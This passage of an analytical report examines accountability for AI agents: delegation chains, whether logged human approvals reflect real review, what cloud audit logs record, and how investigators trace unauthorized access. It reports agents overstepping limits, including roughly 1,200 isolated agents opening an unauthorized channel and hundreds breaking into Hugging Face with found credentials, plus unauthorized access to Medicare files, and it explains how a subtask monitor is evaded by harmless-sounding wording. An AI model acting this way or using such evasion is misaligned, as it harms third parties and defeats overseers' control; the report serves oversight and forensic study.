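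The main critical response on the working group's list came on 12 March from Jeff Lombardo, a security specialist at Amazon Web Services. In his view, each server has to judge the risk for itself when deciding whether to accept an exchange. He doubted that one rule could suit every deployment, because agents choose their routes as they go. He agreed that the security guidance could cover more and that somebody should standardize a chain of actors, but he wanted this in a separate draft.

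Lombardo also rejected the precedent that the analysis cited, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID sign-in service (CVE-2025-55241). The flaw resulted from unsigned tokens and a failure to check which customer a token belonged to, not from a mismatch between a principal and an actor. Chhaya conceded that the connection was weaker than the analysis had suggested, and then asked only that the specifications name the attacks so that implementers would consider them. Chhaya also said that no mainstream authorization server validates the integrity of a chain, but based this on personal knowledge, not a survey.

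Lombardo is probably right that a bank and a hospital need different rules. An auditor therefore can't interpret a chain without knowing the rule that the issuing server was using at the time, and the token doesn't include that rule. Lombardo and Chhaya both suggested adding the work to Dissanayaka's draft, which had already expired.

### Who would have to cheat

The table compares what it would take for a false chain to pass in each design. A party also counts as a "cheat" if an intruder takes over its systems or keys. The rows with agents' signatures assume that someone checks each signature against the agent's published key.

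| Design | Who would have to cheat for a false chain to pass? | Can a hop be missing? | Can a later auditor check it without the issuer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested `act` claims | The authorization server, or an agent that gives it valid but mismatched tokens | Yes, by policy or by mistake | Only that the server signed the token |
| Prasad and colleagues, declared profiles | The authorization server, or someone who misleads it | Yes, deliberately in the subset and actor-only forms | Only that the server signed the token |
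| Prasad and colleagues, verified profiles | The server and the agent whose step is false | Yes, a recipient may see only part of the chain | Yes, if someone kept the agents' proofs |
| Liu and colleagues, server's signature only | The authorization server | Yes, if a transfer bypasses the server | Only that the server signed the record |
| Liu and colleagues, both signatures | The server and the delegating agent | Yes, if a transfer bypasses the server | Yes, while both public keys remain available |
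| Prakash's AIP, with agents' own signatures | The agent that supposedly delegated | Yes, if an agent shares its token without adding a block | Yes, while the public keys remain available |
| Patil's SentinelAgent prototype | The DAS, or anyone with its key | Yes, if agents cooperate outside the DAS | No |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz's separate records | Every party whose records the auditor compares | Yes, if a party records nothing | Yes, using the other parties' records |

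An agent's signature shows an investigator which key approved the transfer, although it doesn't stop an attacker who has that key. With nested `act` claims alone, the investigator couldn't tell whether the finance agent had delegated anything or the server had made a mistake.

The delegating agent's signature also doesn't show whether the recipient knew about the transfer. In the design by Prasad and colleagues, an agent joins the chain only when it acts toward a later service, not when it receives a token. The design includes an optional acknowledgment, `hop_ack`, which a recipient signs to accept responsibility for a particular incoming hop. Signatures from both sides would be considerably better evidence of a transfer than a signature from either one.

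Missing hops are a problem in every row. Binula, an implementer, asked the OAuth mailing list whether servers must always preserve the full delegation history, even when the same actor appears more than once. RFC 8693 sets no common rule for this, so a short chain can result from a short delegation, a privacy policy or a badly configured server. Chhaya suggests replacing each name withheld for privacy with a signed note that something is missing, so that an auditor could tell a deliberate omission from a break in the chain without learning the name.

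No format can record a transfer that the agents don't disclose. Patil lists collusion through side channels and influence between agents without formal delegation as unsolved problems. If the finance agent writes instructions in a shared file and the payroll agent follows them, there may be no hop for anyone to sign.

### A true chain and an unwanted payment

Suppose Acme has the best evidence in the table. Alice signed her grant, the finance agent signed the transfer, the subagent acknowledged it, and the bank kept its own copy. An auditor could then be confident that the subagent had received authority to pay, but she still wouldn't know whether the €2,600 went where Alice wanted.

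SentinelAgent's P2 addresses that question by comparing each subtask with the user's request. It looks for suspicious words, then uses a small language model to check whether the subtask contradicts the request. The system overrides the model's finding of a contradiction if the description contains ordinary office words such as "verify" or "calculate" and no suspicious ones. This reduces false alarms but clearly helps attackers who describe harmful subtasks in ordinary office language. When Patil reworded 23 harmful subtasks to sound harmless, P2 caught three of them.

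P6 and P7 caught the rest, but only because those attacks also needed a forbidden call or output. Patil accepts that an attack would succeed if it used a permitted call, returned a permitted type of output and had a harmless description. A payment to a fraudulent supplier could meet all three conditions.

Better software might not solve this, because the words can be ambiguous. Patil wrote eight descriptions that each fit both a legitimate task and a harmful one. For example, "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could describe community support or a sale of personal data to insurers. The original model detected no contradiction in any of the eight, and the retrained one detected none in six of them. Patil argues that no fixed rule can classify such descriptions without errors, based on these results and a loose analogy with a theorem about computer programs. Eight examples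 don't prove that, and Patil doesn't claim a formal proof, but they illustrate the difficulty. "Pay supplier invoices" accurately describes paying either a real invoice or a forged one, and the delegation chain would be the same either way.

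## Does a logged approval show that a person decided?

A forged invoice and a real one can produce the same delegation chain, so Acme relies on Ben to notice a forgery before it pays. The approval record shows that someone with Ben's passkey pressed "Approve" at 10:12. The record would look the same whether he compared the account number with the last invoice or pressed the button automatically.

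The difference matters for deciding who was at fault. If Ben examined a good forgery and it fooled him, Acme's check worked about as well as such checks can, but if he was approving his two-hundredth request of the morning, Acme had almost no check in place.

### What users of deployed agents do

The best data on approvals come from coding agents, which ask a developer for permission before they run certain commands or change certain files. Most of the figures come from three 2026 posts by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude Code: *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February), *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August). *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent comparison, using session logs that open-source developers chose to share. A *turn* here is the agent's work between two messages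 from the user.

| What users did | How often | Sample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 93% | Claude Code users; no sample size or period given | Anthropic, March |
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% | Claude Code users; no sample size or period given | Anthropic, August |
| Rejected a plan that the agent presented | 39% | Claude Code users; no sample size or period given | Anthropic, August |
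| Let every action run without asking | About 20% of sessions among newer users, over 40% by a user's 750th session | Claude Code users who joined after 19 September 2025 | Anthropic, February |
| Interrupted the agent | 5% of turns among new users, about 9% among experienced ones | Claude Code users who joined after 19 September 2025 | Anthropic, February |
| Interrupted the agent | 4.5% of turns | Claude Code sessions, from almost 18,000 coding sessions over eight months to September 2026 | Baumann and colleagues |
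| Corrected or rejected the agent's work afterwards | 45.7% of turns | The same Claude Code sessions | Baumann and colleagues |

Anthropic's approval rates need some caution because nobody outside the company has checked them, and Baumann and colleagues don't measure permission prompts. Anthropic doesn't give a sample or a period for the figures, so the rise from 93% to 97% can't be read as a trend. The 97% figure also appeared in a post explaining why Anthropic would stop asking users for approval by default.

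Many approvals in a log may not come from a person. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Since 14 August, new sessions on several of its plans have defaulted to "auto mode", in which a second model reviews risky actions instead of the user. A log that records only "approved" would not show which of these happened.

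*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports. In 105 of them, the user's review contributed to the incident. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for a real decision (some reports fall into both groups). People rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong, so these counts can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

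Developers vary in how carefully they say they review permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people don't like to admit this. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so a person who approves routine requests with little thought may still consider an alarming one.

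### Experiments with planted requests

An approval rate can't show whether people would stop a bad request, because nobody knows how many of the requests were bad. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing dangerous.

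Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that constantly asking people to confirm actions doesn't make them safe, but notes that the reviewer still let 11% of the commands through.

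The drop from 17% to 5% fits *habituation*, the fading of attention to a repeated signal, but it may overstate the effect. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point, so testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers also had no code of their own at risk. A developer guarding her own project would probably do better than 13.6%, but the result is still poor enough that an approval of a shell command, on its own, should be treated as weak evidence that a person decided.

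*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from people outside the software industry. In this preregistered experiment, 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group of 34, who decided on every action, approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the others.

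Those participants clearly distinguished between actions. They approved an unrequested call to the airport 88.2% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 20.6% of the time. Some approvals that Yan counts as failures may also have been real decisions, because a person can reasonably accept a helpful step she didn't ask for.

A second group first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. Still, the result is a reason for caution when reading a log, because 133 overreaching actions in this less protected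 group would have had both a user's own rule and her approval on record.

The gap between the catch rates of 13.6% and roughly 60% probably has several causes. Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third were overreach. The coding testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Ben's work is closer to theirs because most invoices are real, although a payment is much easier to understand than a shell command.

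Older research suggests the same but didn't involve agents. Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which people paid limited attention to Android permissions and understood them poorly, and others in which people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly. They also cite work on automation that distinguishes appropriate reliance on a system from *misuse*, which means relying on it too much. *Automation bias* means accepting a machine's suggestion because a machine made it. Anthropic's and Yan's experiments don't isolate this bias, because neither compares how people respond to the same proposal from a person and from an agent. Their results could come from trust in the agent, boredom or poor understanding of the request.

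### What an approval establishes anyway

An approval may be enough to assign responsibility even if it doesn't prove careful thought. Ben's record shows whom Acme asked, what was on his screen and which payment he answered for. If the screen showed the right account and the money went to another, Ben wasn't the cause. If it showed the wrong account, Acme can hold him responsible for not objecting, whether or not he read it.

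A high approval rate may also mean that most proposals were sound. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a model that reviews requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them. On a sample of requests from March 2026 that users had already approved, it agreed 99.1% of the time. Yet it refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Software doesn't get bored by its seven-hundredth request, so fatigue can't explain that approval rate. (The synthetic cases may be easier to recognize than real ones.)

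Users refuse 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans, a gap that could exist whether or not they read the prompts. Anthropic treats the low rate for prompts as a sign that people click through them. But even an attentive user would refuse plans more often, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a request to run a routine test.

Users can also supervise without approving each step. Anthropic argued in its February study that experienced users who let the agent run and interrupt more often are still monitoring it. This is plausible, and Baumann and colleagues support it with their finding that users frequently correct agents. However, most of those corrections came after the agent had finished a turn. A programmer can still undo a bad edit by then, but Ben may not be able to get €2,600 back from a fraudster.

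### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose that Ben handles 1,000 payment requests in three months, that 40 of them are bad, and that he approves 95%. The approval rate depends on three quantities:

```
approval rate = (1 - b)(1 - f) + b(1 - c)

b   share of requests that are bad
c   share of bad requests that the reviewer refuses
f   share of good requests that the reviewer refuses
```

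The log gives only the result, and very different reviewers can produce it. A careful Ben refuses 36 of the 40 bad requests and, by mistake, 14 of the 960 good ones. A careless Ben refuses one request in twenty without reading any of them:

| | Careful Ben | Careless Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests refused, out of 40 | 36 | 2 |
| Good requests refused, out of 960 | 14 | 48 |
| Total refused | 50 | 50 |
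| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| Bad payments approved | 4 | 38 |
| Known-bad tests refused, out of 10, on average | 9 | 0.5 |

The approval rate becomes even less informative when bad requests are rarer. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, and a reviewer who approves everything without looking approves 100%.

Test requests that are known to be bad can separate the two Bens because they measure *c* directly. With ten tests, an auditor could set the passing score at five refusals. The careless Ben would pass less than once in 10,000 attempts, and the careful Ben would fail about once in 7,000. This assumes that the tests are about as hard to spot as real fraud and that the results are independent. Telling apart reviewers whose catch rates are closer takes more tests, because a reviewer who catches only 70% of bad requests would still refuse at least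 nine of ten about 15% of the time.

The 50 refusals can also help show whether Ben was careful. If Acme later learns which of the refused invoices were fraudulent, it will find 36 among the careful Ben's refusals and two among the careless Ben's. This check needs no planted requests, but someone has to follow up on payments that were never made.

A test must be harmless even if Ben approves it, so Acme's payment system has to recognize it and block it. Ben must not be able to tell it from a real request. Acme should also use tests sparingly, since a reviewer who expects one every morning may start looking for tests instead of fraud.

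### Signs of real review in a log

The approval record already contains the proposed step, a copy of the screen and the time of the decision. To judge whether Ben reviewed the payment, an auditor would need roughly this as well:

```json
"review": {
  "decided_by": "person",
  "request_sent": "2026-10-01T10:09:00Z",
  "opened": "2026-10-01T10:11:20Z",
  "decided": "2026-10-01T10:12:00Z",
  "requests_in_past_hour": 4,
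  "past_90_days": { "requests": 1000, "refused": 50 },
  "consequences_shown": [
    "payee account unchanged since March",
    "EUR 2400 of Alice's limit left after payment",
    "payment cannot be recalled"
  ]
}
```

Test results belong in a separate file that Ben can't read. The counts can come from Acme's other records, provided that it logs refusals.

An approval screen can show the full request without helping the person understand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. More detail may not fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which covers three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, participants missed small but important errors in a long display of the agent's steps. A displayed request can also misdescribe the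 action behind it, so the auditor should compare the stored screen with what the agent did.

Ben had the request open for 40 seconds. In Yan's experiment, the group that decided on every action took an average of 142 seconds to make 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each, based on short descriptions in plain language. If Ben had approved the request one second after opening it, that would be strong evidence that he hadn't read it. A long delay is much weaker evidence that he read it, because he might have been on the phone. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labeled as a language model's work but didn't review it more thoroughly overall.

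Whether a logged approval reflects a person's decision may depend partly on how many requests the reviewer receives. Four in an hour is manageable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred, and argues that the second can be less safe because the reviewer tires. This argument is based on modeling, not on observing reviewers, but it is consistent with the decline in Anthropic's experiment. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

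The pattern of a reviewer's past refusals matters more than the total. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking how acceptance rates shift with fatigue. If Ben refuses 8% of requests before ten o'clock and 1% after four, with similar invoices throughout the day, his approvals after four deserve less weight. The paper also recommends choosing a reviewer who doesn't benefit from approval. Ben's record of refusals would mean little if his bonus depended on how fast Acme paid its suppliers.

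Ben can only judge the consequences he can see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment with 80 volunteers that compares four approval screens. Two of the screens contain the same facts, but one lists the agent's history by time and the other links earlier steps to their cumulative consequences. A log that stored only the facts would be identical for both screens, so Acme needs to record the layout as well.

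An auditor should also check that the approval covers the consequence in dispute. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated reviewer had let through and found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. In Anthropic's example, a user's instruction to "clean up" a proposed code change didn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. A person reading Acme's log could similarly mistake Ben's approval of an earlier payment to Norwood for approval of a later one.

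These signs describe how Ben usually works, but none can establish what he was thinking at 10:12. Even if he refuses nine tests out of ten, the €2,600 payment could still be one he missed. Asking him may not settle it either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, in which users often didn't notice their own lapses in oversight. Some of the signs are also easy to fake once people know auditors look for them. Disabling the "Approve" button for the first 30 seconds would make every entry look thoughtful, but it wouldn't help Ben catch a planted invoice.

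## Can today's logs say who authorized an action?

An auditor can judge how Ben reviews payments only if Acme kept the details. Most companies run agents on commercial platforms and use the logs that come with them rather than building their own logging systems. If an auditor can already answer the four questions from those logs once someone has configured them properly, Acme has little reason to wait for a new standard.

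Specialists disagree about whether standards for agents should be evolutionary or revolutionary. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, said at an industry conference that the evolutionary camp was larger, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Otsuka and colleagues are in the revolutionary camp. They call the gaps structural and argue that more engineering effort alone won't close them.

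The logs of five widely used services mostly support the evolutionary camp's view when one person uses one agent within one company's systems, but much less so when there is an approval or a second agent.

### What five services record

AWS CloudTrail and Google Cloud Audit Logs record the requests that people and programs make to Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Microsoft Entra manages accounts and sign-ins, and offers separate accounts for agents. GitHub, which hosts software projects, has a coding agent that prepares changes for a person to review. OpenAI offers business customers an audit log of their organization's account. The table is based on the companies' documentation and assumes the customer has turned on the useful settings. The agent features in Entra and GitHub are recent, so their details may change.

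| Service | Principal | Agent | Credential or scope | Approver | Parent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | An employee, if the session carries her name | The role that the agent uses | Key identifier, but not the rule that allowed the request | No field | No field |
| Google Cloud Audit Logs | The account at the start of the chain, if it belongs to a person | The account that made the request | Each permission checked, and whether Google granted it | No field | Earlier accounts, in order |
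| Microsoft Entra, with Microsoft Graph activity logs | The user, if the agent acts on a user's behalf | The agent's own account | Scopes, and an identifier for the sign-in | No field for a single step | The template the agent came from |
| GitHub's coding agent | The person who assigned the task | Copilot, the agent's name | The agent's session | Whoever approved the proposed change | No field |
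| OpenAI's audit log | The user who changed a setting | At most, a service account | API key identifier | No field | No field |

In CloudTrail, an agent usually appears as a *role*, a set of permissions that a program takes on for a limited time. If Acme's finance agent saved a receipt to Amazon's storage service, part of the entry could look like this:

```json
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
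  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/finance-agent/run-1001",
  "accessKeyId": "ASIA...",
  "sessionContext": { "sourceIdentity": "alice@acme" }
}
```

Alice's name is in `sourceIdentity`. Whoever starts the session supplies that value, and nobody can change it afterwards, even if the program uses the role to take on another one. An administrator can block any session that doesn't include it. However, Amazon can't tell whether Alice set this task, so a carelessly written program that entered "alice@acme" every time would produce a complete but false log. Companies whose employees sign in through Amazon's identity service can use `onBehalfOf` with some services, which is more reliable because Amazon fills it in from the employee's own sign-in.

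Google's log comes closest to a delegation chain. Suppose each of Acme's agents has its own service account, and the finance agent's account obtains a short-lived credential for the subagent's account. Google calls this impersonation, but unlike impersonation under RFC 8693, it keeps both parties visible. The log entry names the subagent's account as the caller and lists the accounts behind it in the `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` field. If the two agents share an account, the log shows only one actor.

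The "parent" field in Entra's sign-in records identifies the blueprint, the template from which Microsoft creates an agent's account. It is easy to mistake this for the agent that delegated the work. Each agent account also has a *sponsor*, a person responsible for it. An investigator can contact the sponsor, but the sponsor may not know about the payment in question.

Microsoft's logs make it easier to connect a token with its use. The sign-in record shows when an agent got a token. A separate log records requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's mail, files and calendars, along with each request's scopes. Both logs contain the same sign-in identifier, so an auditor can trace a deleted file back to the sign-in that led to its deletion. This is a small version of the shared identifier that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, and it works because Microsoft runs both systems.

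GitHub has the best record of approvals, largely because programmers were reviewing one another's changes long before agents existed. It lists Copilot as the author of the coding agent's changes and the person who assigned the task as co-author. If the project requires a review, that person's approval doesn't count, so someone else has to approve the change. The record would therefore show both Alice and Ben, in different roles.

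OpenAI's log mainly covers administration, such as who created an API key or invited a colleague. An agent built on OpenAI's models could make payments without adding an entry to it. Developers' tools can record much more. Anthropic's Claude Code can export an entry for each decision about a tool. The entry includes whether the decision came from a person's one-time approval, a standing approval or a configured rule, which the word "approved" alone would not show.

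### What depends on configuration

Several of the most useful records are off by default. CloudTrail doesn't log reads and writes of stored files unless someone turns that on, and Google leaves most records of data access off. A company must choose to collect the Microsoft Graph log, an account owner must activate OpenAI's, and Claude Code exports nothing until someone enables exporting. Companies have some reason to leave these logs off, because a busy system produces an enormous number of entries, which cost money to store.

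The most important setting is whether the agent has its own account. If Alice shares her login with the agent, even the most detailed cloud log will show only her name. OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that this kind of sharing was the most pressing security threat affecting agents today. It based this on what its members had seen in finance, healthcare and government contracting, where users were handing over passwords, API keys, tokens and even session cookies.

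Suppose Acme gave each agent an account and turned on everything above. It could then show which agent acted and, for work inside one provider's cloud, usually for whom. It would also have a dated entry for each change an administrator made to an agent's permissions, which would help reconstruct the morning's events. But if Alice told the agent in a chat message to stop paying, no administrator changed anything, so the cloud log would have no entry at 10:20. It would also lack her €5,000 total, because none of these services has a field for it. Ben's approval would be recorded only in Acme's payment software.

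The chain would also stop when work moved to another provider. Google's list of earlier accounts can't include an agent that runs at Amazon under an Amazon role unless Acme has linked the two systems, and even then the names may not match. For most companies, this gap probably matters more than any missing field.

### Surveys on tracing actions to a person

Few companies say they can trace everything their agents do, although the surveys that report this come from firms that sell a remedy. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published two of the surveys in 2026, *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* and *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*. Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and agents, published a third, *State of AI Agent Security 2026*.

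| Survey | Sponsor | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* | Strata Identity, which sells identity software for agents | 285 IT and security professionals | 28% can reliably trace agents' actions to a person across all environments |
| *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* | Aembit, which sells access management for software and agents | 228 IT and security professionals | 68% can't clearly tell agents' actions from people's |
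| *State of AI Agent Security 2026* | Gravitee itself | More than 900 executives and practitioners | 21.9% treat agents as independent identities; 45.6% use shared API keys between agents |

The 28% in the first result includes only people who said they could trace actions "across all environments", so the other 72% includes people whose companies can trace some of their agents. A company with excellent records for its main system and none for a forgotten pilot project would have to answer no.

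Otsuka and colleagues cite the same Gravitee figures, but the 45.6% covers only agents' use of shared keys to authenticate to one another.

Even with random samples, the first two results would have margins of error of about five and six percentage points. The samples were not random, which is a bigger problem. People who answer a survey about agent security probably already worry about it, and sponsors have an interest in questions that reveal a gap. On the other hand, respondents were describing their own systems, and people tend to overestimate how well they could reconstruct an event if they have never had to do it. None of these surveys asked respondents to trace a logged action to the person who authorized it.

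The surveys are reasonable evidence that incomplete tracing is common, but they can't establish whether it affects half of companies or nine-tenths. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* gives no figure, but it similarly describes most deployments as relying on hand-managed access lists and unsigned credentials, with no clear chain of accountability.

### NIST's work in 2026

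In their February concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed applying existing standards to the problem. They suggested linking agents to specific users so that somebody remained accountable, linking each action to the agent that took it, and tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from. They also asked how agents could log both their actions and their intent so that any tampering would be detected. The first phase was to cover agents inside companies and exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

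NIST accepted comments until 2 April and received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update. Galluzzo (2026), in the conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, gives a consistent figure of over 600 formal responses. The number shows strong interest, but the respondents aren't a representative sample because anyone could comment, including vendors.

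In its August post, which drew on those comments, NIST warns that shared credentials create the worst accountability gaps where people must not be able to deny a transaction later, as in payments and the sharing of health records. A company can require its staff to use separate agent accounts, but a shop or a bank has little control over the agents its customers use and may struggle to tell an agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance is working on authenticators for agents that would be tied to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

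NIST warns about reflexive approvals. It also points out that an agent can ask its user for more information partway through a task, and could ask for a password this way. The log would then be no better than if the user had shared the password at the start.

After the August post, NIST published a summary of the comments on its project's resource hub. NCCoE now takes feedback on a rolling basis. Galluzzo says NIST is starting with baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing the delegation. NIST has also decided to cover consumer uses, which the concept paper had left for possible later work. This seems sensible, since the consumer cases are harder, according to the August post.

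*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and three co-authors, October 2026) sets out ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Under the principles, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should go into a tamper-evident log that it can't change.

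None of the five logs meets all of this by default. CloudTrail can sign a summary of its log files so that a reader can detect changes, but someone has to enable that option too. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations in enterprise and consumer environments, followed by a practice guide with example architectures and build details. That guide should be more useful to a company like Acme than the tenets, because it will have to show which settings produce which records.

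### When nobody granted the access

All of this assumes that someone gave the agent permission. No one had given OpenAI's agents permission to break into Hugging Face, as they did during an evaluation in July. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later investigated. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports METR's estimate that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation set up an unauthorized communication channel, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared information about access with one another.

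A delegation record couldn't have covered this access, because such a record starts with a grant from someone entitled to give access, and Hugging Face had granted these agents nothing. Even if OpenAI had kept a perfect record of delegation from the engineer who started the evaluation to each of the 1,200 agents, it would have shown permission to take part in a test, not to enter another company's systems. A service that receives a stolen but valid credential will normally log the name of the credential's owner, who had nothing to do with the request.

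The order of events suggests that OpenAI's records were the ones that mattered. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but OpenAI connected the intrusion to particular agents. In its August report, METR also counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Such a count requires records of the individual agents' runs and of what they sent to one another, which Hugging Face's log of incoming requests couldn't provide.

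The second case took much longer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government was told on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Some evidence must have survived until August for OpenAI to make the connection, so the delay of at least six weeks is better explained by nobody noticing the evidence than by a lack of records.

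Retention could easily have made the case harder. Here is how long some of the logs discussed above last unless the customer exports them. (This is for comparison only and has no bearing on which systems Medicare or OpenAI used.)

| Log | Standard retention | Would an entry from 18 June still exist on 10 September? |
|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail event history | 90 days, without file access | Yes, for an administrative change; a file access was never in it |
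| Google, administrative changes | 400 days | Yes |
| Google, data access | 30 days, if turned on | No |
| Entra sign-ins | 30 days on a paid plan | No |
| GitHub audit log | 180 days, but 7 for Git operations | Yes, except for Git operations |

File reads most need a record in a case like Medicare's, but they have the worst results in this table.

### Finding the operator instead

If there is no grant to trace, an investigator can still look for the *operator*, the organization that ran the agent. Suppose that Acme's finance agent finds a password for Norwood Supplies, its supplier, in an old email and uses it to download a confidential price list. The two companies' logs might contain these entries:

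```
Norwood's website
14:07:31 user=warehouse@norwood action=download file=prices.xlsx
         source=203.0.113.40:51822 result=ok

Acme's network gateway
14:07:31 run=acme-1002 process=acme-finance-agent
         source=203.0.113.40:51822
         destination=portal.norwood.example
```

Norwood's entry names one of its own employees, who was at lunch. The investigation could then go as follows:

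1. Norwood finds out who was using the source address. If public registers list only a hosting company, that company's customer records should identify Acme.
2. Acme searches its gateway's log for that address, port and time, and finds the run.
3. Acme's record of the run shows who started it, what instructions and tools the agent had, and how it came across the password.

The port number, 51822, matters because hundreds of agents can share one public address. The two clocks also have to agree closely, because a busy gateway reuses ports. The match fails if the agent sent its request through an outside service, because Norwood then sees that service's address and needs the service's logs too.

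The result identifies Acme as the operator and perhaps Alice as the person who started the run. Neither of them authorized the download, so this is not what a delegation chain would provide, but Norwood still learns whom to hold to account and whose access to cut off.

Knowing which model the agent used is much less helpful. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector* reports that Spain's data protection agency recently announced its first notification of a personal data breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent. The agent found a way to log in, looked for more weaknesses, and was eventually able to alter personal data and read invoices. The agency said the agent used a known language model, but very many people and companies may use the same one.

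An investigator also can't count on running the agent again to see what it does. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop in May, with more than 400 participants, identified this as an obstacle to forensic work, because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions. The record of the original run therefore has to be preserved. Participants also discussed tracing activity across agents' workflows, and the workshop report stresses detailed records of deployed models, agents, identities and outside dependencies.

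Norwood has no right to read Acme's gateway log, so it depends on Acme to search the log, or on a court or regulator to make Acme do so. Operators can also disclose incidents voluntarily. OpenAI has published a framework for disclosing what it calls model misalignment, along with six reports on behavior it observed over the previous six months, and hopes other developers will adopt something similar. A framework like this can help a victim that has noticed nothing, but only after the operator has looked at its own records, which in the Medicare case did not happen until August.
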